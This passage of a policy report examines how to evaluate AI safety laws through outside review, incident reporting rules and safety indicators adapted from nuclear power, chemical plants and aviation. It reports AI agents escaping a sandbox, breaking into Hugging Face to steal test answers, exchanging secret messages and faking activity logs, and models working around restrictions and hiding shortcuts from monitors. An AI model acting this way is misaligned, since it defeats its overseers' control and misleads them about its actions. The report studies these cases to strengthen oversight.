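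Outside reviewers need to see more than the developer's own account, because from that account alone they can spot a bad argument but not a test result it omits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects better terms in future.

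Independent testers also have limits. Kasirzadeh points out that the value of an attack on a model depends on the testers' skill and creativity, which may not match those of real attackers. A safeguard may therefore survive because it is strong or because the testers were weak. Evaluators can check the testers' ability by first giving them a safeguard with known flaws and counting how many they find.

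### Measures that stop working as targets

People who must improve a number often find ways to do so without improving what it is meant to measure. This tendency, known as Goodhart's law, is especially strong in AI training, because training adjusts a model towards whatever earns a better score.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives an example from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured success by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated the improvement and had less evidence for finding the remaining shortcuts.

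Google cited this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Regulators have the same reason for caution. If a law capped the rate of admitted shortcuts, a developer could meet the cap by training the model with such penalties, perhaps without realising what had happened.

Many safety measurements depend on reading a model's reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. A fall in detected misbehaviour could therefore mean less misbehaviour or worse detection. Evaluators can tell which by planting known examples of misbehaviour and checking what share the monitor catches. If it caught 90% last year and catches 45% now, a halving in detected misbehaviour would mean that the actual amount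 had not changed.

Safeguards can also become fitted to their tests. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks that earlier testers found, which is a sensible way to check that old vulnerabilities have not returned. But success against known attacks shows an evaluator only that the developer has fixed those vulnerabilities. Attacks that the developer has not seen and could not have used in training are more informative.

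### When a better result would be evidence for a rule

Suppose a state requires developers to let outside experts attack each new model and to fix what they find before release. Before the rule applies, the experts break one developer's safeguards against biological misuse in an hour. The developer makes changes, and the experts then need 40 hours. This would count as evidence that the rule reduced risk under these conditions:

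- **The rule led to the change.** The developer altered the safeguard because of the experts' findings, and its records show what it would otherwise have released.
- **The test stayed comparable.** Equally skilled experts had the same time and tools, used attacks the developer had not trained against, and published every result.
- **The improvement was real outside the test.** It persisted when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the monitors still caught planted failures.
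- **The measurement was connected to harm.** In a user trial large enough to detect a worrying effect, people with the safeguarded model did little better than people without AI, while those with an unprotected version did much better.
- **The harm did not take another route.** Attackers could not get the same help by stealing the weights or switching to another model.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because it concerns models that the developer doesn't control. The best models with downloadable weights are only months behind the leading closed ones, and anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. If an attacker can do that to a comparable model in an afternoon, safeguards that take forty hours to break on one company's model provide much less protection.

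## What can AI incident reports show?

Incidents can expose failures that nobody thought to test for, and all four AI laws require developers to report some incidents to a public authority. In principle, these reports could become the accident record that AI lacks. So far, though, most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 has come from companies, a victim and journalists.

### What developers must report

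The definition of a "critical safety incident" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four categories:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

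Under the first category, a developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights until someone was hurt, even if the model was the most capable in the world. FindLaw's copy of the act's whistleblower rules has a wider definition, which includes smaller models and weight thefts that lead only to property damage. Employee and company reports will therefore not be comparable, even within California.

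Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois use the same definition as California's reporting duty. The deadlines differ:

| Law | Who receives the report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
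| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, as in New York |
| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The EU's deadlines come from the voluntary Code. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems have a separate reporting duty, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers that duty but not the one for general-purpose models. Readers will therefore need to check which duty any future EU total of incident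 reports covers.

An incident report in California needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must supply much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required contents as a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

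Little of this will reach the public, because all three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's office can pass reports to legislators and the governor, but these copies may leave out whatever companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). SB 53 requires the office to produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals from 1 January 2027 (reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack). New York's summaries start a year later, and the first one from Illinois is due by 1 January 2029. As of early December 2026, no authority has published a count of the reports received under any of the four laws.

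### Databases that depend on the news

In the meantime, researchers rely on databases of public information. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from anyone, usually links to news stories. Editors review them and group stories about the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to collect news articles, pick out those that describe incidents or hazards, and group them. The European Commission wants the EU's monitoring of incidents to match the OECD's framework where possible.

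Both databases miss failures that never become public, such as one a developer finds in its logs and fixes without disclosing it. A chatbot that insults a celebrity, by contrast, may generate dozens of articles. The databases' totals also rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the systems behave as before.

### Who revealed the incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards off and no intended internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

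The attack did not become known through any Californian reporting duty. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena had examined its conditions in July. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests arguably didn't apply. But public accounts didn't show whether the models had tried to hide their actions, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that an attack with limited damage demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

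More evidence of deception came out in August. OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, according to Fortune (2026). Late that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack.

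The condition on deception now looks much easier to meet than it did when the official spoke, but the one on catastrophic risk is still open to dispute. A company could hardly have determined within 15 days whether either was met. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law gets the order wrong, because it requires a company to already have the information that reports are supposed to produce.

EU law may have done better in another case. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and the public learned of it months later from Reuters. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, the EU's reporting duty gave officials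 information that the public didn't have, but if it arrived afterwards, journalists may have prompted it.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these incidents triggered California's law.

In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes its Claude models acting in unintended ways on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

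SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report the tip. The tip injured no one, and it might have deceived the police but not Anthropic. Reporting is also optional for models below the law's compute threshold, which may include Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The announcement doesn't list them, so readers can't check how each one was discovered. The number also depends on what counts as an incident, since the Hugging Face attack could count as one, or as 700 if each misbehaving agent is counted separately.

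California's first yearly summary could therefore report no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though the governor's office spoke that year of dozens of escapes. A count of zero could also mean that companies had ignored the law. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### How reports can double while incidents fall

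An authority never counts incidents directly. It counts reports:

reports = incidents × share of incidents reported

Suppose a law makes developers safer and also makes them report more of what goes wrong:

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the law | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Year after the law | 80 | 50% | 40 |

If a law cut AI incidents by a fifth but companies reported a much larger share of them, the number of reports could still double. An official who assumed that the reported share had stayed the same would conclude that the law had doubled the number of incidents. If companies instead stopped reporting because they feared lawsuits, reports would fall and the law would look like a success. The European Commission has tried to reduce that fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting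 under the EU AI Act*.

With a second list of incidents, evaluators can estimate how many both lists missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For incidents, the estimate is:

total ≈ official reports × press reports ÷ incidents on both lists

Suppose journalists independently uncover 30 of the 100 incidents in the first year and 24 of the 80 in the second. On average, 6 incidents would be on both lists in the first year and 12 in the second:

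- First year: 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100
- Second year: 40 × 24 ÷ 12 = 80

The estimates recover the true fall even though official reports doubled. But the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. If every press story in the second year had prompted the company to file a report, all 24 would be on both lists, and the estimate would drop to 40. Severe incidents are more likely to reach both lists, which also lowers the estimate. Outsiders can't match the lists when the official one contains only anonymised totals, so the authorities would have to do it.

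Developers find more incidents when they look for them. The run of disclosures after the Hugging Face attack may mean that models had become more dangerous, that companies had started to check old logs, or both. Companies could help show which by reporting how many test runs they searched and over what period.

The November recommendations would expand incident reporting in California. Arnold and Llerena also want companies to report thefts of models, losses of control and unexpected dangerous abilities before anyone gets hurt. This would make the reports far more useful, but the number of reports would jump in the first year even if nothing else changed. The state could keep the totals comparable over time by marking which incidents would have met the old definition.

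Members of the public can also report incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose which reports from the public to review. Its yearly summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so the total could rise because a larger staff reviewed more reports, even if no more incidents occurred.

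A count of incident reports doesn't account for how much AI is used. If reports double while AI agents carry out ten times as many tasks, reports per task fall by 80%. Evaluators need both the total and the rate per task, because incidents can increase even as individual tasks become safer. Developers would therefore have to disclose how many tasks their agents carry out, including those inside the company.

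### When minor failures warn of catastrophes

Even a perfect count of small incidents would say little about catastrophes unless the two had causes in common. On an oil platform, fewer gas leaks should mean fewer explosions. More generally:

expected catastrophes = precursor events × chance that each one escalates

Different incidents have different chances of escalating. Suppose there are 100 AI incidents a year. Ninety are embarrassing but could never become catastrophes. The other ten are failures of containment, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to one:

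| | Harmless incidents | Containment failures | Total | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.010 |
| Rule that prevents 80 harmless incidents | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.010 |
| Rule that prevents 5 containment failures | 90 | 5 | 95 | 0.005 |

The rule that cuts incidents by 80% does nothing about catastrophes, while the one that cuts them by only 5% halves the risk.

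The Hugging Face attack looks like a relevant containment failure, because the models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, two of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. Arnold and Llerena are right that stealing test answers is far less harmful than killing 50 people. But a model with a more destructive aim would also have to escape its sandbox and avoid detection, and these models escaped theirs and avoided detection at least for a while. The attack is therefore strong evidence that those defences are weak, but weaker evidence about how likely a model is to attempt something worse.

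An incident's harm can be a poor guide to its importance. The false tip to the Philadelphia police had trivial effects, but it belongs to a group of cases in which models mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. If the same tendency helped cause the Hugging Face attack, a regulator that recorded only serious harm would have missed an early sign of it.

Some catastrophes may have no such precursors. A group planning a biological attack could use a model for months without causing any incident, because its requests might look like ordinary biology questions. The first visible event could be the release of the pathogen. We could learn nothing about this danger from a fall in sandbox escapes. The number of known incidents could also fall because models get better at hiding misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents had already faked parts of their activity logs.

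### Severity, detection and repeated causes

Evaluators would learn more from a few details about each incident than from the total number of incidents. One is severity, which should include the damage, how far the incident could have gone, and what stopped it. An attack by a model is less worrying if a safeguard blocked it than if it ended because it had succeeded.

It also matters who noticed an incident, because when a developer's own monitoring catches it, at least one safeguard has worked. In the Hugging Face case, the victim told the public first, and outsiders still know little about how OpenAI's monitoring performed. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it limited the METR and Redwood investigation to 18 days in June and July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local reports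 that California's attorney general has opened an investigation, which may fill some of these gaps.

An increase in the share of reported incidents that developers caught themselves would be encouraging, but it could also result from better reporting. Incidents that only the developer noticed become known only if the developer reports them, while victims can expose other incidents without the developer's help.

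Slow detection is harder for a company to excuse. SB 53's usual reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice an incident and two weeks to report it still meets the deadline. In Philadelphia, the deadline could have cut only the time Anthropic waited after discovering the tip. Evaluators should record when an incident began, when the developer noticed it, when it stopped and when the developer told the people affected.

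These delays can also be misleading, because the incidents that take longest to find enter the data last. An incident that begins in November 2026 and takes two months to find won't be in a count made that December, so recent incidents will seem to have been found quickly. A comparison between years is fairer if each year's incidents have the same amount of time to be found, such as twelve months, before the delays are calculated.

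Repeated causes may be the most useful evidence. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki to communicate in May and a message board before the attack in July. If the company had traced the first incident to a specific weakness and fixed it, the same weakness should not have contributed to the second. An evaluator could check across many incidents whether a cause that a company reported recurred after its promised fix.

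Evaluators could give a law some credit if companies made the fixes because they had to report incidents, much as British oil companies replaced equipment after the regulator raised specific objections. California's four-item reports would rarely contain enough detail to show whether this happened. The EU's reports should contain enough, but officials would need time to compare them. The Next Web reported in August that the unit enforcing the EU's rules for frontier models had 36 people.

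## Can indicator systems from nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants be adapted?

A simple count of AI incidents gives a model escaping its sandbox the same weight as a chatbot insulting a user. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this problem by estimating how close each serious failure at a reactor came to damaging the core. It also tracks the condition of safeguards between failures, as chemical companies and airlines do.

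In safety engineering, a leading indicator measures a safeguard's condition before any harm occurs. One example is the number of overdue inspections. A lagging indicator counts failures or harms that have already occurred.

### Reactors graded by colour

Under the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, operators report a set of figures every three months. The NRC's *ROP Framework* groups them under headings such as events that could start an accident, the readiness of emergency systems, and leaks from the reactor's cooling system. NRC staff compare each figure with fixed thresholds and publish the result as green, white, yellow or red.

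One figure is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Suppose a reactor ran for 6,000 hours in the past year and shut down unexpectedly three times:

3 × 7,000 ÷ 6,000 = 3.5

The reactor would be white, because green ends at 3. It would turn yellow above 6 and red above 25.

Operators might misreport their figures, so inspectors stationed at each plant check them and examine whatever the figures leave out. The NRC also gives a colour to each problem the inspectors find. The colour depends on how much the problem raised the chance of core damage, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024):

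| Colour of finding | Increase in the chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | 1 in 10,000 or more |

The NRC uses these colours to sort reactors into five columns, from routine oversight to what it calls "unacceptable performance". Operators of reactors in the worse columns face extra inspections, then formal orders, and may eventually lose their licence. The NRC used to rely more on fines, but these often came long after the violation and cost less than the repairs. It now mostly reserves fines for offences such as deliberately misreporting figures or punishing workers who raise concerns.

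Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the best column for 2025 and the other five in the next one. These ratings help the NRC decide where to send inspectors, but almost uniformly good ratings could mean either that the plants are safe or that the thresholds are lenient. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer, and none of the indicators measured corrosion of the lid. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

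For some indicators, the NRC never set a yellow or red threshold because it couldn't link the figures to risk data. The thresholds may also change. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) noted that the NRC had "rebaselined" the process, so anyone comparing colours across 2026 will need to check whether their meanings have changed.

### How close a storm came to damaging a reactor

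The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its analysts study real events and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage.

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at Duane Arnold, a nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel still needed cooling. Two diesel generators supplied power for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and staff bypassed the strainer. The core was not damaged, and inspectors found no more than minor violations.

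Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, scored the event in four steps:

1. He started from a computer model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core and gives each failure a probability.
2. He set the probability to 100% for the things that had gone wrong, such as the loss of outside power and the clogged strainer.
3. He left most of the equipment that had worked at its normal probability of failure, since it might not work next time.
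4. He added up the probabilities of all the combinations.

In the most likely combination, both generators fail, both high-pressure cooling systems fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. This combination had a probability of 2.3 in 10,000, about 35% of the total. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Hunter put the overall chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000. The NRC's report for 2020 shows that no event had scored above 1 in 10,000 since 2012.

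The score is imprecise, with Hunter's 90% range running from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. It also depends on an assumption about the portable pumps and generators that American plants keep for emergencies. Reliability data suitable for the NRC's models did not yet exist for this equipment, so Hunter assumed that it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. Without the portable equipment, the score would have been about 8 in 1,000. The NRC reports events to Congress as "significant" if they score 1 in 1,000 or higher, and this event fell below that threshold because Hunter assumed that the portable equipment would probably work.

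Scoring events by risk, even roughly, can be more useful than counting them. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how analysts identified ten precursors after reviewing 165 event reports from 2024 and one inspection finding. Over ten years there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk but less than 3% of the count.

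Hunter argues that, because no group of precursors shows a significant upward trend, "current agency oversight programs and licensing activities remain effective". This doesn't follow, because a flat trend might reflect better equipment or experienced operators, and a test on about seven events a year could easily miss a moderate increase. Hunter also reports 16 precursors from emergency diesel generator failures in three years, which ties the record.

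### What BP's injury rates missed

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, *Linking OII and RMP data*, 2008). Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and similar mishaps, whereas an explosion usually requires several safeguards to fail, often over a long period in which nobody gets hurt.

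American investigators called for better indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754. Under it, companies sort events and warning signs into four tiers:

| Tier | What a site counts | Who sees the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a set quantity within an hour | The public |
| 2 | Smaller releases | The public |
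| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as pressure beyond safe limits | Mainly the company |
| 4 | The condition of safety management, such as overdue inspections and repairs | Mainly the company |

The thresholds determine which tier an event belongs to. Unlike the thresholds for reactors, they don't trigger a response from a regulator, so the company decides what to do about a bad figure. The public sees mostly the lagging indicators and therefore gets little warning when safety at a site is declining.

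In HSG254, a guide published in 2006, Britain's Health and Safety Executive tells managers to choose a leading and a lagging indicator for every important safeguard. For an alarm that warns when a fuel tank is nearly full, the leading indicator could be the share of alarm tests done on time, and the lagging indicator could be the number of times the tank went above its safe level. Managers set a limit for each indicator and investigate when a figure crosses it.

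Managers learn most when the two indicators conflict. If staff test the alarm on schedule but the tank keeps overfilling, the test is probably checking the wrong thing. If nobody has tested the alarm for months but the tank has never overfilled, the site may have been lucky.

### Confidential reports and flight data

Aviation combines reports from people with measurements from aircraft. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA's analysts remove the names and use their judgement, rather than a numerical threshold, to decide when to send out alerts about hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

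In flight-data monitoring, recorders store measurements such as speed, height and rate of descent, and the airline's software flags any flight that exceeds a threshold, for instance by descending too fast near the ground. A trusted "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, may contact the crew to ask what happened. If many flights exceed the same threshold at one airport, the airline can change its training or procedures. US airlines also share data, with identities removed, so analysts can look for patterns across the industry.

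Pilot reports and flight recorders make up for each other's weaknesses. A pilot can explain why an approach went wrong but may not report it, while the recorder captures every approach but not what the crew was thinking. AI developers could copy both methods by letting employees report to an outside body and using software to search the logs of AI agents for warning signs, such as attempts to use credentials from outside a sandbox.

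### Do indicators predict major accidents?

Elliott and colleagues tested BP's mistaken assumption, that low injury rates indicate a low risk of major accidents, on 1,086 American facilities that held dangerous chemicals. They compared injury rates from 1996 to 2000 with records of chemical accidents in the same period. The 53 facilities that reported a death, an evacuation, major property damage or environmental damage had injury rates 24% lower than the rest.

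Differences between industries could explain this pattern. Poultry processors, for example, have many injuries but fairly small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants tend to have fewer injuries and larger stocks. After Elliott and colleagues adjusted for the hazard at each site, they found no statistically significant relationship in either direction. With only 53 such facilities, the study could have missed a moderate one, but it doesn't support treating a low injury rate as evidence that a plant won't explode.

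The evidence on better leading indicators is thin, mainly because major accidents are too rare. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks*, calculated how often an average facility had an accident that it had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency:

1,970 accidents ÷ (15,430 facilities × 5 years) ≈ 0.026 a year, or one in about 40 years

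The same facility had about three reportable injuries a year, so a company can learn within a few years whether a safety survey predicts injuries. In one company, the survey scores of 12 sites predicted injuries very well. No single site could check within a few years whether a survey predicts major accidents. A European study of six chemical sites tried to check this, but its accident data were too poor to establish a robust link.

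Rosenthal and colleagues found no tool that anyone had properly validated against major accidents. They proposed giving the same survey to 100 facilities that had had an accident and 100 similar ones that hadn't, then following both groups for five years. The follow-up matters because having just lived through an explosion may change how people describe their managers. Corcoran (2004) notes in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* that almost anyone can identify the warning signs after a disaster, but it is much harder to pick them out beforehand.

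Precursors such as gas leaks are more obviously connected to disasters than injuries are. *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* (Vinnem, 2023) reports that such precursors in Norway's offshore industry fell from 2005 to 2013 and then stayed level at around three a month. Norway has had no fatal major accident on an offshore installation since 1985, so the accident record alone could not have shown this change.

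But the same lack of accidents makes it hard to tell how much the change reduced the risk of disaster. From 2013 to 2021 there were roughly 320 precursors, none of which led to a fatal major accident. By the rule of three, the chance that a precursor leads to such an accident could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1%. If that chance also changed after 2005, the risk of disaster may have fallen by much more or much less than the number of precursors.

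### A set of indicators for one AI safeguard

The pairing in HSG254 would be fairly easy to apply to AI. Take a misuse classifier, a separate model that blocks conversations in which someone seeks help with a biological weapon. The limits below are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own:

| Indicator | Type | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of conversations the classifier screens | Leading | Below 99.9% | Find and close the unscreened route within a day |
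| Time since the last independent test | Leading | Over 90 days, or any change to the model or classifier | Test again before any wider release |
| Fixes more than 14 days overdue | Leading | One | Block the affected topics until the fix is ready |
| Planted dangerous requests that the classifier catches | Leading | Below 95% | Improve the classifier and search recent logs again |
| Confirmed bypasses in real use | Lagging | One | Investigate and tell the regulator |
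| Time from a bypass to its detection | Lagging | Over 24 hours | Look for similar cases and fix the monitoring |

Suppose the developer reports no confirmed bypasses in a quarter, but the classifier covered only 98% of conversations because a new phone app skipped it. If users held 50 million conversations, a million went unscreened. The lack of confirmed bypasses is then weak evidence that nobody got dangerous help.

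Suppose that every leading indicator was within its limit, but an outside researcher found a bypass that had worked for three weeks. Perhaps the testers had only tried requests in English. The developer should fix the bypass and add other languages to the independent test, because its indicators had missed the weakness.

The indicators also need to be chosen so that gaming one makes another worse. A developer could reach full coverage by running a cheaper, weaker classifier on every conversation, but that classifier would catch a smaller share of planted requests. Someone other than the team that runs the classifier should write those requests, or the team may end up training it to recognise them.

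Published proposals for AI indicators focus on an earlier stage. In 2025, SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the developers' frameworks, proposed pairing a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a hacking test, with a "key control indicator" for the safeguards. Once a model's score crosses a threshold, the safeguards must meet a matching standard. The same year, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

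Like the NRC's colours, both proposals tie a measurement to a response decided in advance. But they are mainly designed to determine how much protection a model needs, and they do less to show whether that protection is still working months after release. The indicators in the table based on overdue fixes and planted requests are meant to show this. SaferAI's very low marks for measurable safeguard targets suggest that few developers have come close to adopting either kind of indicator.

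### What does not carry over

Analysts could score Duane Arnold because they had a detailed model of a plant whose design changed little from year to year. Even there, the recently added portable equipment changed the score tenfold. An AI developer may replace its model, classifier and monitoring within a few months, so a threshold that made sense for the old system may be too lenient for the new one.

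Nuclear engineers also broadly agree on how a core gets damaged. For a bypassed biology classifier, a similar score would look something like this:

chance of catastrophe = chance the user intends harm × chance the user can do the laboratory work × chance nobody stops them

If evaluators know each of these only to within a factor of ten, the highest plausible answer is 1,000 times the lowest. For Duane Arnold, the top of the 90% range was 20 times the bottom. Evaluators probably can't calculate a score like 8 in 10,000 for an AI incident yet. Investigators could still record which safeguards failed and which remained, and treat an incident as more serious if it got past all but one safeguard than if the first safeguard stopped it.

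Frontier developers are also too few to pool their results as the nuclear industry can with 95 reactors. Suppose all the developers together had ten confirmed bypasses one year and five the next. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. Leading indicators are less affected by small numbers, because a developer can plant thousands of requests in a week.

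The lack of an independent body to hold the data is easier to fix. The NRC checks operators' figures, and NASA, which can't punish pilots, handles their reports. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which doesn't regulate oil companies, collects data on offshore equipment failures, and its *Precursor Safety Data Publications* include yearly reports on well control systems. None of the four AI laws creates a common set of safeguard figures that developers must report regularly.

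Developers might object that publishing such figures would help attackers. The NRC faced the same concern about plant security, and it collects security indicators without publishing them. An AI regulator could also keep details of bypasses private while publishing the number of overdue fixes. Starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois could check the figures, but only if developers had first promised in their frameworks to collect them.

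## Can release decisions be traced to laws and frameworks?

Figures on safeguards can show whether a filter works, but not why the company installed it. To credit a law or framework, an evaluator needs to find a decision the company would have made differently without it. Model releases are useful to study because holding back a finished model costs money and companies usually explain their reasons in public. There are too few such decisions for statistical analysis, so evaluators have to examine them one at a time.

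### How process tracing works

Process tracing is a way to test a causal claim about a single case. The evaluator lists the plausible causes of a decision, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it. For a decision to delay or restrict an AI model, the list might look like this:

| Possible cause | Evidence the claim must pass | Evidence that would nearly prove it |
|---|---|---|
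| Law | The law applied at the time, or the company knew it was coming | An official order, or legal advice that the planned release would be illegal |
| Company framework | The framework already covered this risk | A release plan that changed when a test result crossed the framework's threshold |
| Commercial interest | The restriction cost little or brought in money | An internal forecast that recommended it before anyone raised a safety concern |
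| Shortage of computing power | The model was expensive to run | Wider access as soon as new capacity arrived, with the same safeguards |
| Government pressure | Officials contacted the company before the decision | A request that the company openly disliked but followed |
| Reputation | Outsiders would hear about the decision | Messages in which executives proposed it to improve the company's image |

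Researchers call the tests in the middle column hoop tests. A claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing proves little, since the same evidence often fits other explanations. The tests in the last column are "smoking gun" tests. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, passing one strongly supports a claim, while failing one weakens the claim without eliminating it.

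Some invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose an evaluator starts out 50% confident that a framework caused a delay:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the framework caused the delay | Chance if it did not | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework covered the risk | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| A release plan that changed after the test | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

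Not finding the changed plan matters little, because companies rarely publish such documents.

More than one explanation can be true. If a company is short of computing power and also worried about hackers, either reason alone might have been enough to delay a model. If so, the model would still have been delayed without one of them, even if executives sincerely considered it.

A framework's effect on release decisions is also hard to isolate, because the executives who approve the framework also make those decisions. If they worry about biological weapons, they may write a rule about them and later hold back a risky model that they might have held back without the rule. The most informative cases are therefore those in which the framework required something the company had a strong reason not to do.

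### Two decisions under government pressure

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was cutting off every customer to make sure it complied. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials seemed to be reacting to a narrow way around Fable's safeguards that had revealed only minor, already known software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the directive.

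The government order caused the withdrawal, and other explanations are very unlikely. Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping a product that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its own framework can't explain the withdrawal either, because Anthropic still thought the safeguards were adequate. However, the order was an export-control order and did not apply any of the four AI laws.

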